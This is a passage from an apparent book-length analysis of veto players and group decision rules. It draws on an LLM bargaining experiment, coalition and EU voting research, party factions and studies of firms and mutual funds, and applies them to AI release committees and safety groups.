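A veto can also end a negotiation even when everyone would have accepted a different proposal. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied this with an AI model, Qwen3-Next-80B, instead of volunteers. The model played three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan. Another, the proposer, then made a single final offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

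In one game, the proposer chose from four plans. Its favourite benefited two groups but left the requesting group worse off than the fallback would have. Two compromises benefited everyone.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| The other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
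| The fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requesting group's representative voted no because its group would have lost nine points under the offer, so everyone received the fallback. Together the three groups got 125 points instead of the 169 they would have shared under the requested plan. The standard theory of agenda setting predicts that a proposer will offer the best plan for its own group that the others would accept. Here that was the other compromise, which would also have left the proposer's group better off, with 57 points instead of 41.

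Ali ran 60 such games with two copies of the proposer in each. Both copies saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one saw how many groups would gain under each plan. The groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 31 games when the proposer saw this count and in 6 when it didn't, a difference of about 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59).

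Voters passed all 37 offers that helped every group. The requesting group's representative vetoed the other 83, all of which would have harmed that group. In all 60 games, this representative had asked for a plan that would benefit every group. The proposer had ignored that workable request in each of the 83 vetoed offers, but anyone who read only the votes would conclude that one stubborn party had blocked 83 agreements.

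The count helped only modestly, however. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them half the time, about as often as the proposer that saw the count. Always putting the requested plan to the vote would have offered a plan that benefited everyone in all 60 games, although Ali did not test that procedure with real votes. The proposer may also have simply preferred plans marked with a three, without learning anything about how the others would vote.

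In an earlier set of games with another model, GPT-4.1, the veto protected groups from agreements that would have hurt them. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played twice under each rule, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, all of which left some group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. The proposer was not solely responsible for the missed agreements here. The menus had eight plans and only one compromise, and under unanimity the other two representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers.

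All this evidence comes from games in which a single model played every role, everybody knew the payoffs, and the proposer could make only one final offer. People who can discuss a rejected plan would probably find some of the missed compromises. More capable models might too, since the two tested were more than a year old when Ali published. The results show how a voting record can lead readers to blame the wrong group. In the earlier example, the company has a rule of eight weeks of testing and a release at breadth 8, but all three groups would gain from six weeks and a breadth of 6. If the safety group suggests that package and the product group proposes four weeks at breadth 8, the safety group will veto the proposal. Minutes that list only the proposal and the votes will make the safety group look like the obstacle. If they also list what each group asked for, leadership can see that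 a better proposal was available.

### Volunteers and colleagues

Students in Miller and Vanberg's laboratory earned about £10 an hour. People might bargain harder, or more carefully, when a launch worth millions depends on the result. The kind of prize also matters. Money can be divided into equal shares, which volunteers often treat as fair. There is no equivalent when one group wants two weeks of testing and another wants nine because they disagree about what is dangerous.

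Volunteers also seldom meet again. Miller and Vanberg formed new groups before every game, and although Nunnari kept each committee together for a whole game, games averaged only two or four rounds. Colleagues can return a favour next month or refuse one out of resentment. They can also reject an offer that a stranger would accept, to build a reputation for being tough. Repeated dealings could therefore shorten or lengthen disputes, and these experiments can't show which is more likely.

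To imitate some of the pressures of a career, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) ran an experiment in which committee members cared about appearing competent. They varied how much outsiders could see of the discussion and the votes. More transparency made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, in both discussion and voting, even though members revealed more than the theory had predicted. Publishing each reviewer's vote may therefore make a company's decisions less accurate, even if it makes the reviewers more accountable.

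Hierarchy is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. The volunteers with vetoes kept them until the game ended, and nobody could replace them for voting no. In most companies, a chief executive can remove a veto by changing the approval rule, or replace the head of the safety group for using it. Volunteers with a veto rejected low offers because they were sure of getting another offer. A head of safety who expects to lose the veto after using it can't be sure of that, and may accept terms that the Oxford students would have rejected.

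## Evidence from governments and factionalised parties

A party in a coalition government can lose office by using its veto, so it risks far more than any laboratory volunteer did. Governments also leave long public records, which political scientists can use to check whether governments change policy less when they have more veto players or when those players' policy preferences are further apart.

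### Counting laws and reforms

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, counted laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen western European countries from 1981 to 1991. His sources were an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. For each government he measured the ideological range, which is the distance on a left–right scale between the leftmost and rightmost veto players. Parties between those two don't affect the range.

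Governments with a wider ideological range passed fewer significant laws. Governments passed more if they lasted longer or if their views differed more from their predecessors'. But the sample contained only 75 significant laws, about one per country every two years, so a burst of legislation in one or two countries could have influenced the result.

Later tests gave mixed results, several of which are reviewed in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017). Budgets changed less in countries whose veto players were further apart. In Ireland, however, the distance between veto players had only a marginal effect on the number of significant bills, and a study of how 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions found no support for the theory. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* examined who shapes reforms instead of how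 many pass. It found that in 20 democracies between 1973 and 2000, veto players limited ministers' ability to steer labour market reforms towards their own parties' goals. *Veto Players Revisited* (West and Lee, 2014) found that the effect of veto players on European labour laws depended on party cohesion and on international regimes, which also influence national laws.

Angelova and colleagues also ran their own test on a much larger sample. They read more than 1,000 country reports, most from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and recorded about 5,600 reforms in 13 western European countries over 20 years. The reforms covered social, labour, tax and economic policy, and the average country made about 18 a year. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting national differences, such as a strong upper chamber, could not explain the results.

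Across all governments, the ideological range had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. It mattered only in minimal winning cabinets, which have a majority in parliament but would lose it if any governing party left. In those cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range to 14 at the widest.

This pattern fits the definition of a veto player better than it fits the usual way of counting them. A minimal winning cabinet needs the votes of all its parties, and no others, to pass a law. An oversized coalition can spare at least one party, and a minority government needs votes from the opposition. Tsebelis counts spare parties as veto players too, as he did with Italy's three small coalition partners, but the results suggest that a government can often ignore one. A company's organisation chart can mislead in the same way. A safety group with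 one of three votes on a release committee that decides by majority resembles the spare party.

A result that appears only after researchers divide their sample can be a fluke, but there were good reasons to divide this one. Other political scientists had already questioned whether parties that a coalition doesn't need for its majority had vetoes, and Tsebelis's study of labour laws had also found a significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets. However, the two samples overlap in countries and years, so the studies are not fully independent.

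Demand for change mattered about as much as the obstacles to it. Governments made about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank. They also made more when their views were further from those of recent governments, with the predicted number rising from about 18 a year at the smallest difference to about 25 at the largest. A company's safety policy may also stay the same for years because nobody is unhappy with it, and counting vetoes is not enough to tell whether that is the reason.

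### What the counts leave out

The spatial model requires a position for the status quo, but nobody can place a country's entire tax law at one point on a left–right scale. Angelova and colleagues used the average position of the governments in office over the previous four years as a proxy. The status quo is easier to locate in a company, where anyone can look up whether a rule requires six or eight weeks of testing.

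Party positions are also hard to measure, as Ganghof's criticism of left–right scores shows. Angelova and colleagues took their positions from election manifestos. But those scores did predict more reforms when a government differed from its predecessors, so poor measurement is unlikely to be the only reason the range had no general effect.

Counting reforms treats small and large ones alike, so a government that passes ten small measures looks more active than one that rebuilds the pension system in a single step. When Germany changed its labour laws in 2002, one sentence in a report counted as two reforms because it described both a subsidy for hiring older unemployed people and weaker job protection for them. The choice of years also matters. *Data Base and Sampling*, a note on drawing labour laws from the International Labour Organization's database, describes ending a sample in 1991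 as somewhat arbitrary because deregulation was still under way.

Selection is a more serious problem, because researchers can observe only the vetoes that have survived. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, studied 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015 and argue that institutions with equal formal vetoes restrict governments to very different degrees. They ask when such an institution can be influential without coming under pressure to reform. If governments tend to weaken the vetoes that obstruct them most, the remaining ones will look milder than vetoes in general. Similarly, a company's safety group may have kept its veto for five years because it seldom stopped anything the chief executive wanted.

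Parties also choose their coalition partners. Two parties with distant views may govern together because they agree on the one reform the country urgently needs, and may then pass it quickly. A company's groups have less choice about whom they work with, so distance between their views could cause more trouble than it does in a coalition.

### Voting rules in the European Union

The national governments of the European Union (EU) have repeatedly changed how many of them must agree to a decision. In the Council of Ministers, where they vote on EU laws, many decisions need a qualified majority, which is larger than a simple majority but less than unanimity. In *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, Tsebelis (2005) compared several versions of this rule by calculating what share of all possible coalitions of countries could pass a decision under each.

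The invented company's three groups can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. Four of the eight (50%) can pass a decision under majority rule, but only the coalition of all three groups (12.5%) can do so under unanimity. If the company adds two more voting groups, the share of coalitions that can pass a decision stays at 50% under majority rule but falls to about 3% under unanimity.

| Members and rule | Share of coalitions that can pass a decision |
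|---|---|
| 15 countries, rule before the Treaty of Nice | 7.8% |
| 15 countries, Treaty of Nice (2001) | 8.2% |
| 25 countries, Treaty of Nice | 3.6% |
| 25 countries, European Convention's proposal (2003) | 22.5% |
| 25 countries, text agreed in Brussels (2004) | 10.1% |
| 25 countries, unanimity | 0.000003% |

At Nice, EU governments disagreed about whether to count weighted votes, countries or population. Each insisted on its favourite measure, so they required all three: about 72% of the weighted votes, a majority of the countries and 62% of the population. In an EU of 25 countries, the second and third requirements ruled out only 712 of the 1.2 million coalitions that met the first. They were almost redundant, much like an "absorbed" veto player, who accepts any change the other players accept. The Convention therefore proposed to drop the weighted votes, the one requirement that made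 decisions difficult, which would raise the share of winning coalitions sixfold.

A company may add requirements to its release form in the same way, with each group insisting on its own test. The number of tests is a poor guide to how hard it is to release a model, because one demanding test may stop nearly every model that the others would stop. Removing the others would then save work without making releases much easier.

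The figures measure how easy it is to assemble a winning coalition, not how quickly one forms, which may take years. They also treat every coalition as equally likely. Tsebelis concedes that countries with nearly identical preferences could pass decisions often even if few coalitions were large enough to win.

The Convention's proposal failed at first because changing the voting rule required every government's consent, and Spain and Poland refused. The existing rule, set by the Treaty of Nice, favoured them, giving each 27 votes to Germany's 29 although each had about half of Germany's population. Spain belonged to 86% of the winning coalitions under the Nice rule but would have belonged to only 68% under the Convention's. Its refusal kept the Nice rule in force, and the text that governments agreed the following year gave Spain 71%. Spain and Poland had no veto over ordinary decisions by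 qualified majority, but their veto over the rules protected their influence on those decisions. A safety group's veto over the release procedure could protect its influence on releases in the same way.

### How the euro countries got round a veto

A single objector can lose its veto if the others can act without it. In December 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, EU leaders discussed a Fiscal Compact, an agreement on stricter budget rules. All of them except Britain's agreed to adopt it, according to Miller's *The Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance* (2012). Luiss LEAP's *Should the eurozone be less intergovernmental* (2022) notes that without unanimity, governments could not include the compact in the EU's own legal framework. Instead, all 17 euro countries and eight of the ten other members signed a separate treaty.

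The new treaty also removed the veto each signatory would have had at ratification. Peers (2012) explains in *The Stability Treaty* that it would enter into force once twelve of the 17 euro countries had ratified it. One country's parliament or voters could keep that country out but could not stop the rest. It would have taken six euro countries to block the treaty.

Governments still had to agree on the text, and they went through six drafts. A negotiator can win over an objector by offering a concession on another issue, by compromising on the disputed point or by removing it. The drafters mainly removed disputed points, by narrowing a provision's scope or making its wording vaguer, so that governments with different views could all accept it.

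Vague wording leaves the disputed point to whoever interprets the rule. In his analysis of the EU's voting rules, Tsebelis argues that judges and officials gain power when legislators find it hard to pass laws, because legislators are then less able to overrule them. Suppose the product, leadership and safety groups agree on a rule that requires "adequate testing". If a release manager decides that three weeks is adequate, that decision will stand, because it lies within the groups' core of two to nine weeks.

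The separate treaty is harder to imitate in a company. A government that stayed out of the Fiscal Compact did not have to follow its budget rules. If a product group releases a model over the safety group's objection, the whole company bears the consequences, and people outside it may too. The groups could use the method for a decision that affects only those who join, such as adopting a new testing tool, which two teams could do while the third keeps its own.

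### When a faction has a veto

The statistics treat each party as a single actor, but many parties contain factions, organised groups whose members act together to get posts, policies or other benefits. Party rules seldom give a faction a formal veto, but it has one in practice if the leadership cannot pass a measure without its votes, if it can bring down the leader, or if it can leave and take so many politicians and voters with it that the party loses power.

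A faction's size is a poor guide to whether it has a veto. Suppose two factions each have 45% of the votes at a party congress and a third has 10%. If the two large factions refuse to work together, each needs the small one's support to win. The small faction is then the only veto player, because it can form a majority with either large one. It would lose its veto if the two large factions agreed to cooperate.

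Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed for most of the period after 1955, provides examples of threats that worked and one that did not. *Rethinking Factionalism* (Boucek, 2009) describes how a bloc of four factions refused to help their own party's government survive a vote of no confidence. In the 1990s, defections put the party out of office for nine months. The 37 members of parliament who rebelled against a privatisation bill in 2005 also had enough votes to cause trouble, but Prime Minister Koizumi could replace them. He denied them the party's nomination and won the election by a landslide.

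A faction can credibly threaten to leave only if it has somewhere to go. In Britain, the electoral system makes it hard for new parties to win seats, so dissenters usually stay and fight inside the old ones. This weakens the faction's veto, though the quarrel may last longer. Pannowitsch, in *The Importance of intra-party veto player for multi-level dynamics of party politics*, treats the executive boards of German parties as internal veto players alongside the factions, because a proposal may need a board's approval whichever faction supports it.

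### Two parties that rewarded factions

Boucek argues that a party can move between three forms of factionalism. In the cooperative form, separate groups work together, often while a party is still forming. In the competitive form, they oppose one another over policies or leaders. Factionalism becomes degenerative when the groups mainly serve themselves by dividing up jobs and money. Italy's Christian Democrats went through all three forms and collapsed in 1994. The LDP also had factions from the start and divided posts among them, but it survived.

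Both parties began as coalitions of groups that needed one another. Alcide de Gasperi brought several Catholic groups together in the Christian Democrats after the Second World War, and fear of communism discouraged them from quarrelling. The LDP formed in 1955, when two conservative parties with eight leadership groups between them merged after the rival Socialists reunited.

Competition among the Christian Democrats increased in the 1950s. De Gasperi gave his own faction far more than its share of seats on the party's executive, and factions on the left protested. In 1964, the leadership responded to such protests by guaranteeing every faction party and government posts in proportion to its size. The change was fairer to existing factions, but it also gave ambitious politicians a reason to start new ones. By 1982 the party had twelve factions, up from three in 1947.

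In 1968, an official named Massimiliano Cencelli turned the principle into a formula. Invernizzi (2020) explains in *Electoral Competition and Factional Sabotage* that each faction received ministries according to the percentage of party members who belonged to it. Factions therefore enrolled people who had died, had emigrated or did not know they were members, and delayed applications from their rivals' supporters. In 1976, two of the party's senators revealed that more than half of the membership cards were false. That year the party raised its membership fee and ordered officials to accept applications immediately. Membership fell by 360,000, or 21%, apparently because many of the recorded members had not been real. The share of newly registered members rose from 6% to 15%, apparently because many real applicants had previously been turned away.

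Factions that received less than the formula promised could punish the government without admitting it, because some parliamentary votes were secret. Alliances shifted as faction leaders looked for the winning side, and different majorities controlled different party bodies. Governments led by the Christian Democrats lasted nine months on average, yet the party's decisions stalled. Party leaders who wanted reform, such as Zaccagnini in 1976 and de Mita in 1982, could not get strong backing for it. A company that replaces its head of product every few months may likewise seem to be changing while its safety policy stays the same.

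The LDP's rules also rewarded factions but made it less attractive to start a new one. Most electoral districts had three to five seats, and several LDP candidates could compete in each. If too many ran, they divided the party's vote and lost seats, so faction leaders coordinated nominations. Promotion was slow and depended on rank within a faction. A member of parliament needed at least six re-elections to reach the cabinet, and anyone who left a faction risked losing their place in the queue. The party also limited its president to two terms, so a faction that lost a leadership contest could expect another chance soon. From 1957 to 2000, the number of factions stayed between five and seven.

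| | Christian Democrats | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| How factions shared posts | In proportion to size | In proportion to size, with a bonus for the largest |
| Reward for leaving a faction | A new faction got its own share | Politicians risked losing seniority and campaign money |
| Number of factions | Twelve by 1982 | Five to seven from 1957 to 2000 |
| Main costs | Stalemate, corruption and collapse | Expensive campaigns, scandals and periodic infighting |

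The comparison suggests that the number of veto players depends partly on the incentives the rules create. If a company gave every safety team a seat on its release committee, a team could double its votes by splitting in two. A fixed number of seats for safety would remove that incentive, but the teams would then have to settle their differences before voting.

However, two parties are too few to isolate the effect of one rule. The Christian Democrats also faced a huge corruption investigation and lost their main rallying cause when communism fell. Vetoes did not cause either event, but they made it harder for the party to respond. The LDP faced a weak opposition, so its factions had little to gain by leaving.

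### Too many factions or too few

Dilling (2017), in *Organizational Choices and Organizational Adaptability in Political Parties*, studied why some Christian democratic parties in western Europe adapted to social and political change better than others, and found that those with a moderate level of factionalism did best. He argues that suppressing factions also does harm, which is a reason not to conclude from the Italian case that a party is safest without them.

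Dilling's explanation starts with how each party first chose its leaders. Politicians have a strong incentive to form national factions if the procedure is centralised, because whoever controls that single contest controls the party, but little incentive if regional or other organisations fill the leadership. Factions, or their absence, then become entrenched in the party's rules and habits. He combined statistics with a detailed comparison of the Italian, Austrian and German parties, based partly on archives, and then checked the argument against four more parties.

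| Party | First method of choosing leaders | Factionalism | Ability to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (DC) | Centralised | High | Weak |
| Portugal (CDS-PP) | Centralised | High | Weak |
| Austria (ÖVP) | Decentralised | Low | Weak |
| Netherlands (CDA) | Decentralised | Low | Weak |
| France (MRP) | Decentralised | Low | Weak |
| Germany (CDU) | Mixed | Moderate | Strong |
| Luxembourg (CSV) | Mixed | Moderate | Strong |

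Italy's party was gridlocked by its factions while society changed. Austria's party had few factions but was made up of regional branches and entrenched leagues. It failed to bring in new social groups and dissenting politicians or to renew its leadership. Germany's party absorbed rival parties and their voters and avoided major splits.

Choosing parties from one political family makes the comparison fairer, because they all faced declining church attendance and, if they survived until 1990, the end of the Cold War. But only two of the seven adapted well, and those two differed from the rest in other ways. Researchers also have to decide what counts as "moderate", and knowing which parties succeeded could influence that decision. This risk is somewhat smaller in Dilling's account because the parties chose their first leadership rules long before the crises that tested them. He limits the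 argument to parties with internal competition and formal leadership elections, which excludes most companies.

The Austrian case is still a useful warning for a company without open factions, because departments with fixed responsibilities can be as rigid as factions. People whose concerns fit no department may have nobody to speak for them, such as a researcher worried about a risk that neither the safety group nor the security group covers.

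Invernizzi is more optimistic about changing the rules. In her model, each of two parties contains two factions, which divide their efforts between campaigning for the party and sabotaging each other. The party sees only a ranking of its factions, which a faction can improve by either method, and decides how much of the rewards to give the higher-ranked one. It should reward that faction generously if campaigning raises a faction's rank more effectively than sabotage does, and treat both factions equally if sabotage is more effective. Factions also sabotage each other more when a party that loses an election still gets a share of power, because winning the election then matters less to them than winning inside the party.

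A company might give extra computing power to whichever group has the better quarterly score. If the score counts serious faults found before release, the groups will look harder for faults. But if it counts how many of the group's own projects finish on time, each group has a reason to delay the reviews the other is waiting for. In that case, dividing the extra computing power equally would be safer.

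Invernizzi's model assumes that a party sets its rewards to win elections. But the people who would have to change the rewards may owe their positions to the existing ones. Dilling concludes that party elites are unlikely to reduce factionalism even when they realise it is doing harm, which would explain why the Christian Democrats kept Cencelli's formula for decades. A chief executive who does not depend on any one group can more easily change the rewards.

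Members may also support leaders they disagree with. *Investing in Agreement* models ordinary politicians who want to change their party's position but may gain the influence to do so only later. In this model, parties in which more people have influence over decisions should change position more often, whereas veto player theory would predict that they change less often. The two predictions are compatible if influence means being able to propose changes and persuade others, which gives a party more chances to move, rather than being able to block changes. A company that wants to hear more views can therefore let more people propose changes and advise on them without adding a veto.

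Some of the dispute over whether factions help or harm is about definitions. *The Study of Intraparty Frictions* (2024) distinguishes private differences of preference, disagreement that people express, and conflict, in which the organisation formally responds. It finds that voters tend to react well to disagreement inside a party and badly to conflict. A safety group that argues openly for nine weeks of testing is expressing disagreement. This becomes conflict if leadership opens disciplinary proceedings against the head of safety for doing so, and findings about disagreement may not apply to conflict, or the reverse.

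### From parties to companies

Members of a deadlocked coalition know roughly when voters may remove one of its veto players. Angelova and colleagues found that governments made about a fifth fewer reforms in election years than in other years, and made more when much of the term remained. Groups in a company have no such date. The head of safety might leave next week or stay for ten years, so waiting for a more agreeable successor is riskier. Losing an election also shows a party that its quarrels are hurting it, whereas a company can neglect its safety policy for years without losing customers.

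A safety researcher who resigns also loses more influence than a politician who leaves a party. The politician can keep their seat, at least until the next election, and vote against former colleagues. The researcher loses access to the company's models and computers and any say in the next release, so the resignation may simply leave the safety group with less support.

The greatest difference is that a company usually has a chief executive who can settle the dispute. Christian Democrat leaders depended on the factions for their jobs, and no higher authority could impose a decision on the governments that disagreed about EU voting rules. The party cases are more relevant when authority at the top of a company is divided, for example when each half of the board supports a different group and neither half can appoint or dismiss the chief executive alone. Each group can then block a decision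 through its allies on the board, even if the release policy gives it no veto.

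## Evidence from companies and technical agencies

Companies and public agencies usually have someone at the top who can settle a dispute, but they can take years over plans that hardly anyone opposes. One possible reason is the number of approvals each plan needs.

### Seventy approvals in a row

The best-known study of this problem is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), a book first published in 1973. The US Economic Development Administration planned to create jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California, by paying for an aircraft hangar and a terminal for a growing company to use. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the agency had the money, local people seemed to support the plan and there was little conflict, but almost nothing had happened several years later.

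Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 clearances the programme needed. If each has a 99% chance of success and they are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. The result is very sensitive to the chance of success for each clearance, and to whether people can ask again after a refusal.

| Chance of each approval | Chance of all 70 if every refusal is final | Chance of all 70 if each refused request gets a second try |
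|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |

Approvals are also seldom independent. If the first has a 95% chance, and each later one has a 99.9% chance because people have seen others agree, all 70 are granted 89% of the time. Officials can also combine requests. If they group the 70 approvals into ten packages of seven, and each package has a 95% chance, all ten are granted 60% of the time.

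Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how programmes proceed. The broader claim is that longer chains of decisions make programmes less faithful to their original aims. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, found that researchers had hardly investigated this claim since the early 1980s, although policymakers still believed it.

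The number of approvals a project needs may therefore predict how long it takes better than whether it succeeds. If each request takes a week and people make them one at a time, 70 requests take 70 weeks. If each has a 95% chance of approval, second tries add only three and a half weeks on average. A company could save far more time by requesting all the approvals at once than by persuading the few people who refuse.

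Seventy signatures also don't mean seventy veto players, since one office may have to sign at ten stages. A second try works only if the first refusal came from a misunderstanding, a missing document or something else that can change. A safety group that refuses a release because the model failed a test will refuse again until someone fixes the model.

### When the chief executive decides after discussion

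*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines how quickly eight microcomputer firms made strategic decisions in 1984 and 1985. Eisenhardt's research group interviewed every member of each firm's top management team and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. The paper uses pseudonyms for the firms.

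| Firm | How the disagreement ended | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Triumph | Chief executive decided after discussion | 1.5 for each of two decisions |
| Forefront | Chief executive decided after discussion | 2 |
| Zap | Executives sought consensus, with the chief executive deciding if they failed | 3 |
| Promise | Executives sought consensus, with the chief executive deciding if they failed | 4 |
| Omicron | Main opponent left; in a later decision, the board demanded a result | 12, then 6 |
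| Neutron | The firm's own product fell behind, so it sought a partner | 12 |
| Alpha | Chief executive decided alone before a deadline | 12 |
| Presidential | Opponents left | 18 |

Eisenhardt calculated that decisions averaged 2.8 months in the four fast firms and 14 months in the four slow ones. A vice-president at Promise called the fast firms' procedure "consensus with qualification". Everyone discusses the question and tries to agree. If they can't, the chief executive decides, often with the vice-president whose area it concerns.

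At Forefront, some executives thought a new product would take engineers away from a more innovative one, some wanted it to answer a competitor, and others preferred to extend an existing product. After a series of meetings, the chief executive made the decision, although some vice-presidents still disagreed. Presidential's executives also argued about a new product but kept waiting for consensus, which one of them said "essentially gave everyone veto power". They debated for a year whether to work with an American partner and decided only after several opponents had left the firm.

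Eisenhardt found no link between decision speed and either the amount of conflict or the chief executive's power. Alpha's autocratic chief executive spent most of a year working alone on one product. When the whole team opposed it, he quickly chose another without consulting anyone. Removing other people's vetoes does not make a leader decide, and a leader who works alone may lack the information or confidence to do so.

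The fast firms also considered several options at once. While Zap negotiated with possible partners, it arranged bank credit and prepared to sell shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, it made a deal with its second choice. Presidential spent nine months on one option and, when that failed, took another five to find a replacement. A company whose groups have vetoes could benefit even more from preparing alternatives, because the groups would not have to start again after a refusal.

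All four fast firms were growing, while one of the slow firms went bankrupt and another recovered under a new chief executive. Eisenhardt called the evidence linking speed to performance tenuous. Trouble in a firm may also slow its decisions, and she developed her explanation from the same eight firms it explains. *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, her earlier study with Bourgeois, covered only four microcomputer firms.

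Letting the chief executive decide has drawbacks too. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, found that centralised power led to political behaviour, meaning the often covert things executives do to increase their influence. Autocratic chief executives did this themselves and provoked it in their subordinates. Consensus with qualification may avoid some of this because it gives executives a real hearing.

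Under this procedure, the chief executive is the only veto player. In the earlier example, three vetoes kept the seven-week testing rule in place. Here, testing would drop to leadership's preferred five weeks as soon as discussion failed. The procedure may be a good way to choose testing software, which the company can replace next year, but it gives much less protection if the chief executive is wrong about a model that could do irreversible harm. The company could have the head of safety share the final decision on such models, but that would restore a veto and the possibility of stalemate.

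### Unanimous and independent fund managers

Mutual funds provide a larger test of whether vetoes prevent mistakes, because they must report which shares they own and anyone can later see which purchases did well. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used them to test Sah and Stiglitz's model of false approvals and false refusals. The sample contained 609 American funds, which made 153,457 decisions to buy shares between late 2004 and early 2007.

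Csaszar sorted the funds into three kinds using descriptions from Morningstar, an investment research firm. Some had a single manager, some had several who decided unanimously, and some had several who each bought shares independently. Csaszar counted a purchase as bad if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average stock the fund might have bought. A missed opportunity was a stock the fund had not bought that did at least as well as that average.

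To make funds comparable, Csaszar measured each one against 100,000 random portfolios with the same number of stocks from the same range. A score of zero means the fund's errors were as large as a random portfolio's, and a higher score means larger errors.

| How the fund buys | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Missed opportunities (score) | Bad purchases (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All managers must agree | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
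| One manager decides | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Any of several managers can buy | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Funds that required unanimity bought fewer stocks, lost less on bad ones and missed more gains on good ones than funds whose managers bought independently, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted. The two kinds of error almost cancelled out in all three kinds of fund. Unanimity therefore changed which mistakes the funds made but did not reduce their total.

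The scores imply that funds with independent managers chose stocks with bigger gains and bigger losses. The number of stocks each fund bought can't alone explain the scores, because the random portfolios were the same size. If one enthusiastic manager can approve a purchase, a fund will buy some shares that colleagues would consider too risky. By the same reasoning, a release committee that needs unanimity may approve the most predictable models and reject both the best and the worst.

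Decision structure accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error, although a large effect would have been surprising because share prices are so unpredictable. The difference between unanimous funds and those with one manager was too small to distinguish from chance. The study is therefore good evidence that requiring everyone's consent has different effects from letting anyone act alone, but weak evidence about what happens when a company with one decision-maker adds a second veto.

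The funds rarely changed their structure, so Csaszar could not compare the same fund before and after a change. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed that they had to agree. He found no effect of structure on decisions to sell, which fund managers told him were semi-automatic. This fits the theory, since a voting rule should matter only where people deliberate, but it also means that the rule does not govern some decisions.

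For a fund, missing a $1 gain is as bad as losing $1, but for an AI developer one kind of error can matter much more than the other. IBM used vetoes for ordinary business. Csaszar describes its "nonconcur" policy, which let any department veto a project that began anywhere in the company. Louis Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993, later blamed the policy for long delays and bitter disputes.

How a team shares power may also affect the quality of its choices. According to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*, Patel, Sarkissian and Xia found that fund teams whose members had similar power did better than teams with centralised power. This is a reason to be cautious about copying Eisenhardt's fast firms, whose chief executives had the last word. The finding doesn't show that equal members need vetoes, because they could decide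 by majority.

### Decisions that leave the problem behind

A group can make a decision without solving the problem that worried its members. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, studied organisations whose goals are unclear, whose members don't fully understand how their work produces results, and whose decision-makers come and go. Universities were their main example. They treated each occasion for a decision as a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

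In this model, an organisation can decide by resolution, oversight or flight. In resolution, people work on the problems until they solve them. In oversight, they choose quickly, before the relevant problems reach the meeting. In flight, a problem moves to another meeting, which makes the original choice easier but leaves the problem unsolved.

Suppose a release committee can't agree because nobody knows whether the company's monitoring will detect misuse. If the committee approves the model before the monitoring report arrives, it has decided by oversight. If it approves the model after someone refers the question to a new working group, it has decided by flight. In both cases the minutes show a unanimous release, but the monitoring is no better than before.

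The original evidence came from a computer simulation in which ten decision-makers faced ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Cohen, March and Olsen ran 324 versions, varying the workload and the rules about who could take part. Flight and oversight were very common, and resolution dominated mainly when problems could not easily move elsewhere or the workload was light. The simulation shows that simple rules can produce such decisions, but not how often real organisations make them. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, also argued that the computer program did not match Cohen, March and Olsen's verbal theory.

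At Presidential, one of the firms Eisenhardt studied, executives chose a new product before considering how it would fit with the firm's existing ones, and a year later they still had no plan. At both Presidential and Omicron, another of the firms, disputes ended because the objectors had left, though nobody had answered their objections.

A veto tied to a particular problem can prevent flight, where a decision goes ahead because the problem has been moved elsewhere. For example, the release rule could require a named person to confirm that the monitoring detects a given share of test attacks before the model is released. Referring the question to a working group would then not make the release any easier. But such conditions can accumulate, and if every group can attach its own unsolved problem to every release, the company will soon have its own 70 clearances.

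### Fear and withheld information at Nokia

Nokia was the world's largest mobile phone maker when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. Six years later, it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) investigated why Nokia responded so badly to the iPhone. They drew on 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts, and focused on 2005 to 2010.

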